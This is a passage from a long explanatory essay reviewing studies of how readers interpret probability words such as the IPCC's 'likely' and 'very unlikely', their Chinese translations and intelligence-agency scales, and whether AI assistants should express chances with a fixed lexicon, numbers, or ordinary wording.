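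The report calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", and its definition includes outcomes whose probability is not well known. A reader who sees "low-likelihood" can't tell whether the authors think the chance is small or don't know how large it is. Readers can also easily mistake "low confidence", which describes the evidence, for a low chance.

This wording resembles how people use "possible" in which-outcome tasks, where they attach it to the highest value on the chart. But unlike the IPCC's authors, the people in those experiments knew how rare the value was. How readers translate "cannot be ruled out" into a percentage is an open question, because studies of IPCC wording have focused on terms from the official list.

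### What readers make of the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) ran the first large test of the list on readers, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 report, four of which the researchers had altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the chance they thought the authors intended and the lowest and highest chances that would fit.

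One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The other two groups saw the mixed format, and for one of them the printed ranges were narrower than the official ones. These are the median estimates, with the groups combined in pairs:

| Term | IPCC range (%) | No range in the sentence (%) | Range in the sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90 | 86 | 90 |
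| Likely | Above 66 | 67 | 70 |
| Unlikely | Below 33 | 33 | 24 |
| Very unlikely | Below 10 | 33 | 17 |

Without the printed ranges, the volunteers' median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". That is only slightly below the 40% that people in Kucharski's survey gave "could happen", so for these readers "very unlikely" conveyed a low probability only a little better than a possibility word. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

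The table behind the button made only a small difference. Of the volunteers who had it, 16% gave a range for "likely" that fell entirely within the official one, compared with 8% of those who didn't. Printing the ranges in the sentences worked better, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the official limits, down from 53%.

Some of the sentences were hard to follow. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves and heavy rain would *not* become more frequent. Since the figures average each person's answers to three sentences, someone who answered 5% twice and then misread the double negative, answering 95%, would average 35%. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, so such misreadings can't be the main explanation.

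Another partial explanation is that errors near the end of a scale can be larger in one direction than the other. Someone who misjudges a 5% chance can guess at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. Scattered answers will therefore pull the average towards 50% even if readers have no tendency to moderate what they read. This affects medians less, though, and the medians also moved towards 50%.

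Budescu, Por and Broomell's 2012 survey of the American public again found that readers interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to the middle of the scale. Political and environmental views also affected the numbers people gave, whereas the Illinois study had found no clear pattern. People who believed more firmly in climate change gave higher probabilities when interpreting predictions of it. The mixed format helped regardless of these views.

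The largest study covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication, describes the study. People read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group had the IPCC's table, and the other saw each term with its range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges beside the terms brought estimates closer to the IPCC's ranges and made people separate the four terms more clearly.

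Other readers have done better. In the 2020 paper, Juanchich and colleagues asked 196 Americans and 198 British psychology students to interpret IPCC predictions, with a button on each page that showed the official range. For "unlikely", 82% of the Americans and 67% of the students gave an estimate within the range. For "very unlikely", the figures were 65% and 44%. Part of the gap between the two terms arises because a 33-point range is easier to hit than a 10-point one.

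There is therefore good evidence that the mixed format helps readers understand what number a term stands for. The evidence is weaker for tail outcomes, where printed numbers only partly helped readers in the which-outcome and sea-level experiments.

### The scale in Chinese

The IPCC publishes its reports in the six official languages of the United Nations, so each term needs five translations. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, tested the Chinese translations. They compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in Shandong, then 80 people in a London park with 105 in a park in Jinan. Participants gave a percentage for each term, which was shown by itself, without a table or any mention of climate.

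The Chinese edition of the 2007 report translated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, which literally means "impossible". About half of the Chinese students gave it 0%. For the main comparison, Harris and colleagues replaced it with a better translation, *bú dà kěnéng*.

The Chinese translation of "likely" had a less obvious problem. The IPCC used *kěnéng*, which can also mean "possible", just as *bù kěnéng* means "impossible". Readers' median estimate for *kěnéng* was 50% in both Chinese groups, well below the official 66% and the same as for "about as likely as not". Norwegian students in Juanchich and colleagues' 2013 study also put "possible" at about 50%. The translators seem to have put a possibility word on the scale by accident, and readers treated it as one. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Chinese speakers used *kěnéng* for chances anywhere from 20 to 95%.

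The Chinese readers also had more trouble with the order of the terms. Only 6% of the students in Shandong ranked all seven as the IPCC does, compared with 37% in London. In the parks, 9% of the Chinese readers and 20% of the British readers did. Most of the British readers therefore got the order wrong too, and some of their errors were basic. One woman in London, thinking aloud, said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

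Better translations would help, but perhaps not enough, because the earlier study also found that Chinese speakers produced fewer probability expressions than English speakers. Translation into French also poses problems. In 2020, Juanchich and colleagues looked for alternatives to the IPCC's terms and preferred phrases with "probability", because French has no direct equivalent of "likelihood" and a translator might turn "chance" into "luck".

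An organisation that wants one scale in several languages would do better to keep the same numerical ranges and choose the words separately for each language. It could ask readers of each language what numbers they attach to candidate terms and pick the terms that fall in the right ranges, instead of translating the English list. Harris and colleagues go further and recommend printing numbers beside the words, since numbers need no translation. The study in 17 languages supports this recommendation, because printing the ranges made people's interpretations more alike across languages and closer to the official definitions.

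### Should the ranges change?

Budescu proposed that the IPCC move the boundaries of its terms to where ordinary readers put them and remove the overlaps, so that each probability has exactly one term. Budescu also proposed always printing a range beside a term, and letting report authors narrow that range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)" where the default is 60 to 85%.

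For the first proposal, researchers set new boundaries using the numbers that Americans gave the terms in everyday use, then checked them against Australian and British readers' answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" changed most, because readers use both terms far more broadly than the IPCC does.

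This is a real improvement, and testing the boundaries on different people was the right way to check it. But only the boundaries changed. Readers understood the sentences exactly as before, and three in five answers still fell outside the ranges. A broader "very likely" would also tell readers less, and the same words would mean different probabilities in old and new reports. The case for changing the boundaries is strongest if the IPCC keeps printing words alone. If it printed the range every time, a mismatch between the word and readers' intuitions would do less harm.

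The proposal to allow narrower ranges has some experimental support. The Illinois volunteers who saw narrower ranges in the sentences gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers seem to notice how precise a forecast is.

### Should the IPCC drop "unlikely"?

The other main criticism of the list concerns directionality. All four terms for chances up to 66% contain a negation, counting the "not" in "about as likely as not". Juanchich and colleagues (2020) argue that these terms steer attention towards the outcome not happening, and suggest positive ones such as "a small probability" in place of "unlikely".

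In a test of how this affects decisions, 55 students played a landslide expert who decides whether to evacuate an area. Each student made 48 decisions, half after a negative phrase and half after a positive one. Students earned 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for an unnecessary one. If they chose not to evacuate, they lost 50 points if there was a landslide and none otherwise.

If the chance of a landslide is p, evacuating earns 20p − 5(1 − p) points on average, and staying earns −50p. The two are equal at p = 1/15, so evacuating is better when the chance is above about 7%.

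Students evacuated more often after the positive phrases, although they had judged both kinds to mean similar chances. The consequences were mixed:

| | Negative phrases (%) | Positive phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and a landslide came | 11 | 6 |
| Evacuated, and none came | 17 | 31 |
| All wrong decisions | 28 | 37 |

The students made more mistakes with the positive phrases, but each mistake lost them fewer points, and they earned more points overall. When they imagined a community that had stayed and suffered casualties, they also blamed the forecaster less if the forecast had used a positive phrase. Yet they rated the negative phrases as more useful for making decisions.

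The result depends on the game's landslide rates, which were set at the top of each IPCC range, so "very unlikely" landslides happened 10% of the time. At 5%, the middle of the range, staying would have been the better choice and the extra caution would have lost points. Whether a positive phrase is more cautious also depends on the sentence. The paper notes that "it is unlikely that the flood wall will hold" is a stronger warning than "there is a chance that it will hold".

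A larger set of eight experiments with 4,150 people followed in 2025. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared "unlikely" mainly with "a small probability" and "a small possibility". The second of these is especially relevant here because it is a possibility word with its size attached. In one experiment, 481 British residents interpreted one of two phrases and also used it to complete a sentence about a chart of sea-level projections:

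| | It is unlikely | There is a small possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance the phrase suggested (%) | 24 | 19 |
| Named a rise that no model projected (%) | 60 | 11 |
| Thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists (%) | 48 | 22 |

People gave "a small possibility" an average of 19%, far below the 40 to 50% they usually give "possible". Adding "small" seems to remove most of the overestimate that makes possibility words misleading, though 19% would still be too high for a battery life with a 5% chance. Nearly everyone's answers also stayed within the range of the chart with this phrase, which was not true of "unlikely".

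The 2025 paper is mainly about scientific consensus. In another experiment, people read newspaper headlines and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree. Their estimates were higher when the headline said "a small possibility" than when it said "unlikely". The difference was large for a rise in temperature and small for a fall in rainfall. Some participants may have understood the question differently from how the researchers meant it. When asked how many scientists would agree with a forecast that 3°C of warming is unlikely, they could have counted the scientists who expect 3°C of warming, and that number should be low.

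Writers often avoid "unlikely" by calling the opposite outcome likely, and the Sixth Assessment Report uses "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely". This rephrasing had mixed results in an experiment with 802 people. Saying that warming would "likely" *not* reach 3°C suggested less agreement among scientists than saying there was "a small probability" that it would. A range of 10 to 33% did about as well as "a small probability". Contrary to the researchers' expectations, none of the four versions made people more concerned about climate change than the others.

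In Euronews (2025), Juanchich defends the change by saying that communities can't safely ignore a 20% chance of an extreme rise in sea level. This is a good reason for a government deciding on flood defences, but a more awkward one for the IPCC, which tries to stay neutral on policy and would be choosing its words partly for the decisions they encourage. The 2020 paper argues that the present terms aren't neutral either. It mentions a compromise, "it is unlikely but there is a small probability", which is clumsy but draws attention both to the chance that the outcome won't happen and to the chance that it will.

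### How the IPCC's own authors read the scales

A list can only work if the people who write with it agree on what it means. Kause and colleagues surveyed experts who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018. They asked for the range of chances meant by "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with "high confidence" or "medium confidence", and counted how many answers fell within the official limits:

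| Wording | Within the official range (%) |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50 |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42 |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20 |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18 |

These figures are low for people whose job includes using the terms, though many of the experts may have been new to the job. The figures for "medium confidence" probably understate how well the experts understood the terms. It is reasonable to widen the range when the evidence is weaker, but an expert who took "likely" with "medium confidence" to mean 55 to 90% would count as wrong.

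The deeper problem is that authors can combine the two scales in different ways. Suppose 95 of 100 runs of a climate model show an outcome, but the authors don't fully trust the model. Some would lower the term from "very likely" to "likely" to account for their doubt. Others would keep "very likely" for the model's result and express their doubt with a confidence level. Readers can't tell whether the likelihood term already includes doubt about the model.

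Janzwood found both views in interviews for *Confident, likely, or both?* with authors who worked on three special reports from 2018 and 2019. Some treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. Uncertainty terms have also become much more common in the summaries for policymakers, rising from an average of about four a page in the Fourth Assessment Report to about eleven in the two special reports of 2019.

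In Kause and colleagues' survey, 81% of the physical scientists said they always or very frequently followed the IPCC's guidance on confidence, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers.

### When there is no number to give

To show a limit of the scale, one expert in that survey asked what the likelihood is that mainstream economics is right about things. There are no repeated cases to count and no model runs that could supply a percentage, so a number would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

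Under the IPCC's guidance, how authors express uncertainty depends on how much scientists know. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and agreement in words, without assigning a likelihood or confidence level. If they know only the direction or rough size of a change, they can add a confidence level. They should use likelihood terms only when they can work out a probability and have high confidence in it. If they have a full distribution of outcomes, they should quantify its tails as far as possible.

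Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that words are useful to the IPCC, which chose them partly because its authors' estimates can differ widely. A term like "likely" lets the authors agree on a sentence without agreeing on a number. But Budescu and colleagues argue that readers disagree even more. It is hard to believe that any author meant less than 70% by "very likely", yet a quarter of the volunteers read it that way. A range such as 80 to 95% could express the authors' disagreement without adding the readers' disagreement.

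That reply works for "very likely", which already has a range, but less well for "cannot be ruled out", which has none. Authors who don't know the chance of a 2-metre rise can't be expected to print one, but they may still be able to give an upper limit. If they would all reject "about as likely as not", they could write that they can't estimate the chance but judge it to be below 33%. This would prevent the worst overestimates. If they can't set even an upper limit, they could write that the probability is unknown, whereas "cannot be ruled out" leaves readers to guess which of these they mean.

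### The Seventh Assessment Report

As of early December 2026, the IPCC does not appear to have published a new scale for its Seventh Assessment Report. It also left the 2010 guidance unchanged for the sixth. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a paper for workshops held in February that the IPCC has not formally endorsed, still refers authors to the 2010 note. According to an IPCC announcement (2026), experts were to review the first draft of the new report's physical science volume between August and October.

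A change is still possible. The February paper says that the IPCC's general procedures are due for review, and that one aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the way authors assess uncertainty. It also describes medicine's methods for grading evidence as complementary to the present guidance. These ideas concern how authors reach a judgment, and wouldn't by themselves change the overlapping ranges, the negative terms or the habit of printing words without numbers.

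The same paper says that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, because these depend on expert judgment of the evidence, including knowledge not yet published. GPT-5.4 did almost perfectly on a different task, putting ready-made forecasts into the IPCC's seven terms.

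## Should AI assistants use a fixed list of probability words?

Judging by GPT-5.4's results, a developer could probably get an assistant to use the IPCC's terms consistently. But readers also have to understand those terms as intended, and an assistant has other ways to tell them about an unlikely outcome.

Suppose a garage's records show that one kind of car repair most often takes two weeks, and that 5% of such repairs take more than six weeks. A customer asks an AI assistant with access to these records how long the repair will take, and it answers, "It could take six weeks."

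This is true, but it leaves out the most common repair time and the chance of a long delay. It also leaves the number ambiguous, because "six weeks or more" has a chance of about 5%, while "up to six weeks" has a chance of 95%. The customer also can't tell whether the estimate is based on hundreds of past repairs or on a guess.

Here is what the assistant might write under four different policies:

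| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Fixed lexicon alone | "The repair is very unlikely to take more than six weeks." |
| Fixed lexicon in mixed format | "The repair is very unlikely (0–10%) to take more than six weeks." |
| Numbers with plain description | "Two weeks is the most common time. About 1 in 20 of these repairs takes more than six weeks." |
| Ordinary wording, adapted to the reader | "It should take about two weeks, but it could run past six, so have a backup for your trip." |

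The first two answers leave out the two weeks because a lexicon gives words for chances, and the most common value in a range can have a low chance. If 30% of these repairs take two weeks and every other time is rarer, two weeks is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and that word would badly mislead the customer. The assistant could use the lexicon for a wider outcome, such as the repair taking three weeks or less, or it could skip the lexicon and say that two weeks is the most common time.

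### The right word depends on the list

Official lists disagree about "unlikely", and only one of these allows it for a 5% chance:

| List | "Unlikely" (%) | Terms for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 0–33 | Unlikely, very unlikely, extremely unlikely |
| NATO intelligence | 10–40 | Highly unlikely |
| US intelligence | 20–45 | On the line between "remote" and "very unlikely" |
| British Defence Intelligence (older list) | 15–20 | Remote, highly unlikely |

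The older British list also has gaps. It has no word for a 22% chance, because "unlikely" stops at 20% and the next term starts at 25%.

An organisation that writes only its own reports can keep to one list of probability words. An AI assistant may summarise a climate report and a military report that define "unlikely" differently. If it copied the word from both, it would be using two definitions, and if it translated both into its own list, its summaries would no longer match the originals' wording. Printing the source's probability range beside the word would avoid the problem.

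### Setting the boundaries from readers' answers

The ranges can be based on how people already understand the words, instead of being chosen by a committee. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this for four of the IPCC's terms in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They asked Americans for the lowest, best and highest percentage they associated with each term, then set the boundaries in two ways.

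The peak-value method uses only the best estimates, rounded to the nearest 5%. For each term, it counts how many people gave each percentage. The count for "very unlikely" is larger at low percentages, and the count for "unlikely" is larger further up the scale. The boundary between the two terms is where the counts cross.

The membership-function method also uses the lowest and highest percentages. It assumes that a term's fit rises in a straight line from 0 at a person's lowest percentage L to 1 at their best estimate B, then falls in a straight line to 0 at their highest percentage U. For a percentage p, the fit is (p − L)/(B − L) between L and B, and (U − p)/(U − B) between B and U. Ho and colleagues averaged these fits over everyone in the sample and put the boundary between two neighbouring terms where their averages cross.

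A hypothetical reader might say that "very unlikely" covers 0 to 25% and fits best at 10%, while "unlikely" covers 10 to 40% and fits best at 25%. At 15%, "very unlikely" is the better choice, with a fit of 0.67 compared with 0.33 for "unlikely". At 20%, the two figures swap, so "unlikely" is better. The boundary for this reader is 17.5%.

With the American answers, the second method gave these ranges:

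| Term | IPCC (%) | From readers' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Unlikely | 0–33 | 15–40 |
| Likely | 66–100 | 40–75 |
| Very likely | 90–100 | 75–100 |

"Likely" now starts at 40%, below an even chance, because the method divided the whole scale among four terms and included no term for the middle, such as "about as likely as not". The best range for a word therefore depends on which other words are on the list. Among the IPCC's readers, most people's answers still fell outside the new ranges, though fewer did than before.

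The two methods can also give quite different results. In another study, Ho and colleagues derived ranges from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them on 27 British ones. On average, 79% of the British answers fell within the membership-function ranges, compared with 58% for the peak-value ranges and 56% for the ranges used by Britain's Defence Intelligence. These averages assume that all answers for "even chance" fell within range. The peak-value method put "very unlikely" at 15 to 25%, and only 12% of the British analysts agreed. So collecting data from readers doesn't guarantee a better list, at least with samples this small.

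Neither method would suit "possible". If some readers think of rare events and others of a probability near 50%, the averaged curve has two peaks. The word might then get two separate ranges, or none if "very unlikely" fits better at the lower peak and "even chance" at the upper one.

### "Realistic possibility"

Britain's intelligence yardstick does include a possibility phrase, "realistic possibility", which means a chance of roughly 40 to 50%. An assistant that followed the yardstick couldn't use the phrase for the chance that a repair takes more than six weeks, which would prevent the worst misunderstanding. The range is also close to the number people usually give for "possible" or "could happen".

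It is less close to what people understand by the phrase itself, to which Kucharski's respondents mostly gave a higher probability. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, call the phrase especially vague and warn that a list with such terms could make the worst choices of wording official.

British analysts may have had trouble with "realistic possibility" too. Defence Intelligence's older list defined it as 25 to 50%, and Ho and colleagues report that almost none of about 25 analysts gave an answer in that range. But their supplement gives the upper limit as 50% in one table and 40% in another. If they used 40%, they would have counted answers of 45 or 50% as outside the range, even though the definition allowed them.

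Defining one possibility word doesn't stop a writer from using the others. An assistant could keep "realistic possibility" for chances of 40 to 50% and still write "it could take six weeks" in the next sentence. To protect readers from this, the list would also have to cover "can", "could", "may" and "might", either by banning them for outcomes with a known chance or by requiring a number beside them. A complete ban would be awkward because assistants also need "can" for abilities and "may" for permission.

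### Words, numbers or both

Two experiments with intelligence forecasts allow a direct test of the first three policies. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) recruited 924 people, about half of them Australian, for *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the percentage the writers meant.

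One group saw only the probability words. A second could click a link to the official American list, a third could see the range by hovering over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

Mandel and Irwin used NATO's list and 1,202 people from Canada and the United States. Their participants looked at the list, then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians and said what probability the analyst had in mind. The forecast contained "likely" or "unlikely", the word with its range, or only the range. These are the shares of best estimates that fell within the official range:

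| Format | Wintle and colleagues (%) | Mandel and Irwin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word, no list | 59 | – |
| Word, list behind a link | 64 | – |
| Word, range under the mouse | 65 | – |
| Word, list shown beforehand | – | 40 |
| Word and range | 82 | 69 |
| Range alone | – | 69 |

#### The lexicon alone

A list helps readers little if they have to consult it. Only 47% of the people given a link to the list opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. About as many people used the mouse-over version, and they used it more often. Wintle and colleagues also measured how far each person's lowest-to-highest range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% without a list and 66% with the range in brackets, but only 44% for people who had used the link and 49% for people who had used the mouse-over.

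The results from the NATO list look even worse. People had read the definitions moments earlier, yet the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Almost a quarter of the people who saw only the word answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw only the range. Some of these people may have meant "I don't know". Mandel and Irwin think that about one person in ten can't turn such words into numbers, because that many gave 50% as their answer, their lowest value and their highest value.

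Some of the 50% answers may instead come from the wording of the forecast, which was that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. In the version without percentages, "half" was the only proportion in the sentence, and a hurried participant could easily have reported that instead of the chance. This might help explain why people did so much worse here than in the study with American reports. But even after leaving out everyone who answered about 50%, people who saw only the word agreed less with the list than those who saw numbers.

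#### The mixed format

Both experiments support printing the range next to the word. In the repair example, the customer would see "very unlikely (0–10%)" and could no longer take it to mean a 40% chance of a long delay.

Part of the improvement probably comes from copying. Somebody asked for a lowest and highest percentage can copy the two percentages in the sentence without thinking about what "unlikely" means. This is fine if the aim is to get the range across, but the experiments don't show that people learn the list and will understand the word when they next see it alone. Wintle and colleagues note that even weather forecasters who are trained to connect certain phrases with certain numbers vary as much as other people do when the context changes.

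Readers can also misunderstand the range in brackets. In "very unlikely (0–10%)", the range defines the term, but a reader may take it as the forecaster's own estimate of the chance of a long delay. The garage's records give 5%, which is more precise than what the assistant has told the customer. Mandel and Irwin raise this objection and prefer to give a range without the word, so that the range can describe the uncertainty about the event itself.

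A single number beside the word would avoid the confusion. Wintle and colleagues describe how Barnes's Canadian intelligence unit added scores out of ten to its forecasts between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, they got used to the numbers, which also drew more attention to the judgments behind them. This is a manager's account and not a controlled test, but it covers eight years of real work. Scores out of ten are too coarse for a 5% chance, since the nearest ones are 0 and 1.

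#### Numbers without the word

In this experiment, people understood the probability exactly as well from the range alone as from the word and the range together.

Adding a word to a number may do harm in some cases. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues (2016) on the risks of a cancer treatment, in which people saw either "up to 1 in 10" or the same figure with a word such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the word overestimated them by much more. This effect may be specific to "common", which is a strange word for something that happens to at most one patient in ten. "Very unlikely" doesn't conflict with 5% in the same way, but it has a negative slant that "1 in 20" lacks. In the experiments with "unlikely", some people named an outcome that never happens even when the number was printed.

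A number still needs a clear sentence around it. "A 5% chance of six weeks" is as ambiguous as "could take six weeks", so the third policy combines numbers with plain description. "About 1 in 20 of these repairs takes more than six weeks" gives the chance, the limit and the group of cases.

Mandel and Irwin describe a recurring pattern in which people prefer to give words but receive numbers, and they accept that words are easier to produce. Ease is a weaker reason for a program to use words, because it can write "1 in 20" as easily as "could". But the program needs a basis for the number, which the garage's records provide here. When a model has only its own uncertainty about a fact to go on, the percentage it states can be a poor guide to whether it is right, as the tests in several languages showed.

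### What could a reader check?

A customer with one car can't check any of the four answers from how long the repair takes. Even if it takes seven weeks, "very unlikely" and "1 in 20" may both have been good forecasts. Checking them requires data from many repairs, so the garage, the developer or a customer who asks to see the records would have to do it.

Suppose someone records how long the next 100 repairs of this kind take, and delays to one car don't affect the others. If each repair has a 5% chance of taking longer than six weeks, there is only about a 3% chance that ten or more will. Ten late repairs would therefore be a good reason to doubt "about 1 in 20".

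"Very unlikely", defined as 0 to 10%, is harder to refute. If the true chance is 10%, as many as 15 late repairs out of 100 wouldn't be remarkable, and 16 or more would happen about 4% of the time. Without a published definition, the same words can't be checked, because the assistant's developer could say afterwards that they meant something broader. "It could take six weeks" is consistent with any number of late repairs, from none to all 100.

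The best argument for a lexicon over ordinary wording is that its definitions are set before the results come in. Without a lexicon, a researcher has to work out afterwards what probabilities an assistant's words stood for, and the probabilities that VOCAL fitted this way varied sharply between subjects. The argument doesn't favor a lexicon over numbers, because "about 1 in 20" has just as public a meaning as "very unlikely" and gives a more precise prediction.

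### Fitting the words to the reader

The fourth policy looks the hardest to check, but it is the only one that can fit the answer to what the customer plans to do. A customer who leaves on a long drive in seven weeks needs to know that 5% of repairs take more than six weeks. If the customer has a second car, "about two weeks" may be enough, and a list of probabilities would be a nuisance.

The assistant creates a problem if it also adapts its words for the chance. If it writes "could run past six" to the first customer and "will almost certainly be done by then" to the second, they would get very different ideas of the same records, and the first may think the chance of running past six is near 40%. Readers already take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the consequences are severe, so an assistant that chooses stronger words when more is at stake would exaggerate the chance further.

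An assistant could in principle fit its probability words to each customer, but this wouldn't work well because the surveys showed that people aren't consistent enough in how they understand words like "could". Even if the assistant knows that a customer takes "very unlikely" to mean 20%, writing "1 in 20" is simpler than finding a phrase that the customer hears as 5%.

Montgomery, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) propose adapting the language to professions instead of individuals. They argue that professional work involves kinds of uncertainty that percentages can't capture, and that members of a profession should develop the wording together instead of leaving it to an algorithm. Doctors and mechanics do face different kinds of uncertainty. A mechanic may know exactly how often a part arrives late, while a doctor may be unsure whether a patient's symptoms belong to one illness or two.

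That is a better reason to let professions choose how to describe their evidence than to let them choose their own words for a 5% chance, since the patient or the car owner usually belongs to neither profession. A shared vocabulary would help most where both the writer and the reader use it daily.

### Objections to a list

Several objections to a fixed list apply only when the words appear without numbers. Readers don't look up definitions, but they wouldn't need to if the sentence included the number. The difference between the two groups of readers of "possible" would also matter little if an assistant wrote "possible (about 5%)", although some readers might still give the word more weight than the number.

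A fixed list is harder to create for an assistant that answers in dozens of languages because, as the IPCC's Chinese terms showed, translating one list isn't enough. Testing separate words for each language would take a lot of work, and the results might not carry over between countries that share a language. Using numbers avoids most of that work, though the sentences around them must still be translated correctly.

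Weak evidence is a problem for all the policies. "Very unlikely" sounds equally firm whether it is based on 2,000 repairs or on a mechanic's memory of twenty. Putting the phrase on a fixed list may even make it look more official than the evidence justifies. "5%" has the same problem, perhaps more so.

The IPCC uses a second scale for confidence, which readers and even authors find hard to combine with its scale of probability words. For a repair, an assistant can instead add one plain sentence, such as "This is based on 2,000 repairs since 2022" or "The garage has seen only twenty of these, and one took more than six weeks." The second gives the same 5% and shows how few cases it is based on. If there are no records, the assistant could write that it doesn't know how often long delays happen, a fact that would be hidden if a list forced it to choose a term.

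Defenders of a lexicon can reply that assistants won't always have a number, and that a rough term is better than an arbitrary "could". Mandel and Irwin, who are otherwise very critical of such lists, write that a list may be better than none where ease matters more than transparency, because it steers writers away from the vaguest expressions. Models are also well suited to keeping to a list. GPT-5.4 used the IPCC's terms almost perfectly, but the researchers had given it the probability estimates. In most conversations the model would have to estimate the chance itself, and a consistent vocabulary wouldn't correct a bad estimate.

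### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave. Neither appears to tie any probability word to a percentage.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes closest to the fourth policy. By default, the assistant should express uncertainty about facts and predictions in natural, conversational language, and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. As a rule of thumb, the assistant should mention its uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences.

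The Spec gives sample phrases sorted by situation. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" are for when the assistant has no leading guess. "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" are for when it has a leading guess with a decent likelihood of being wrong. Others give the source of the doubt, as in "If my sources are correct".

In the Spec's example, "might" marks the model's best guess, but in "the repair might take more than six weeks", it marks an outcome that happens one time in twenty. A model that follows both the Spec and ordinary usage will use the word in both ways, and the reader has to work out from the context which is meant.

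For uncertain quantities, OpenAI asks for round numbers and terms like "about" or "or more", and allows ranges. One of its sample answers gives a range of 100 to 150 for the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age. An assistant following this guidance could say the repair takes "about two weeks" or "two to six weeks". The range is better than "it could take six weeks", but a customer can't tell from it that two weeks is the most common time, or that one repair in twenty takes longer than six.

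The Spec also ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This gives a model a reason to hedge when it is likely to be wrong, but the ranking doesn't distinguish between a hedge that suggests a 5% chance and one that suggests 40%.

These passages may have changed, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Spec in December 2025 and on August 18, 2026. The August update clarified how assistants should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and made other small changes. The notes mention no lexicon and no change to the advice on percentages. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, so OpenAI's models may not write this way yet.

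*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, says less about wording. It generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and rejects help that is watered down by hedging everything. It also lists being "calibrated" under honesty, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. That doesn't settle whether Claude should express 5% as "very unlikely", "1 in 20" or "could".

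The constitution's general view of rules is relevant here, although it doesn't discuss lists of probability words. Askell and colleagues write that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. They think rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability and ease of evaluation become critical. By that standard, it would be easier to justify requiring a set format for the chance of a dangerous side effect than for every remark about the weather.

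OpenAI's default allows such a format, because developers building on its models can ask for numbers. A garage could instruct its assistant to give the most common repair time and the share of repairs that take more than six weeks, and to name the records both figures come from.
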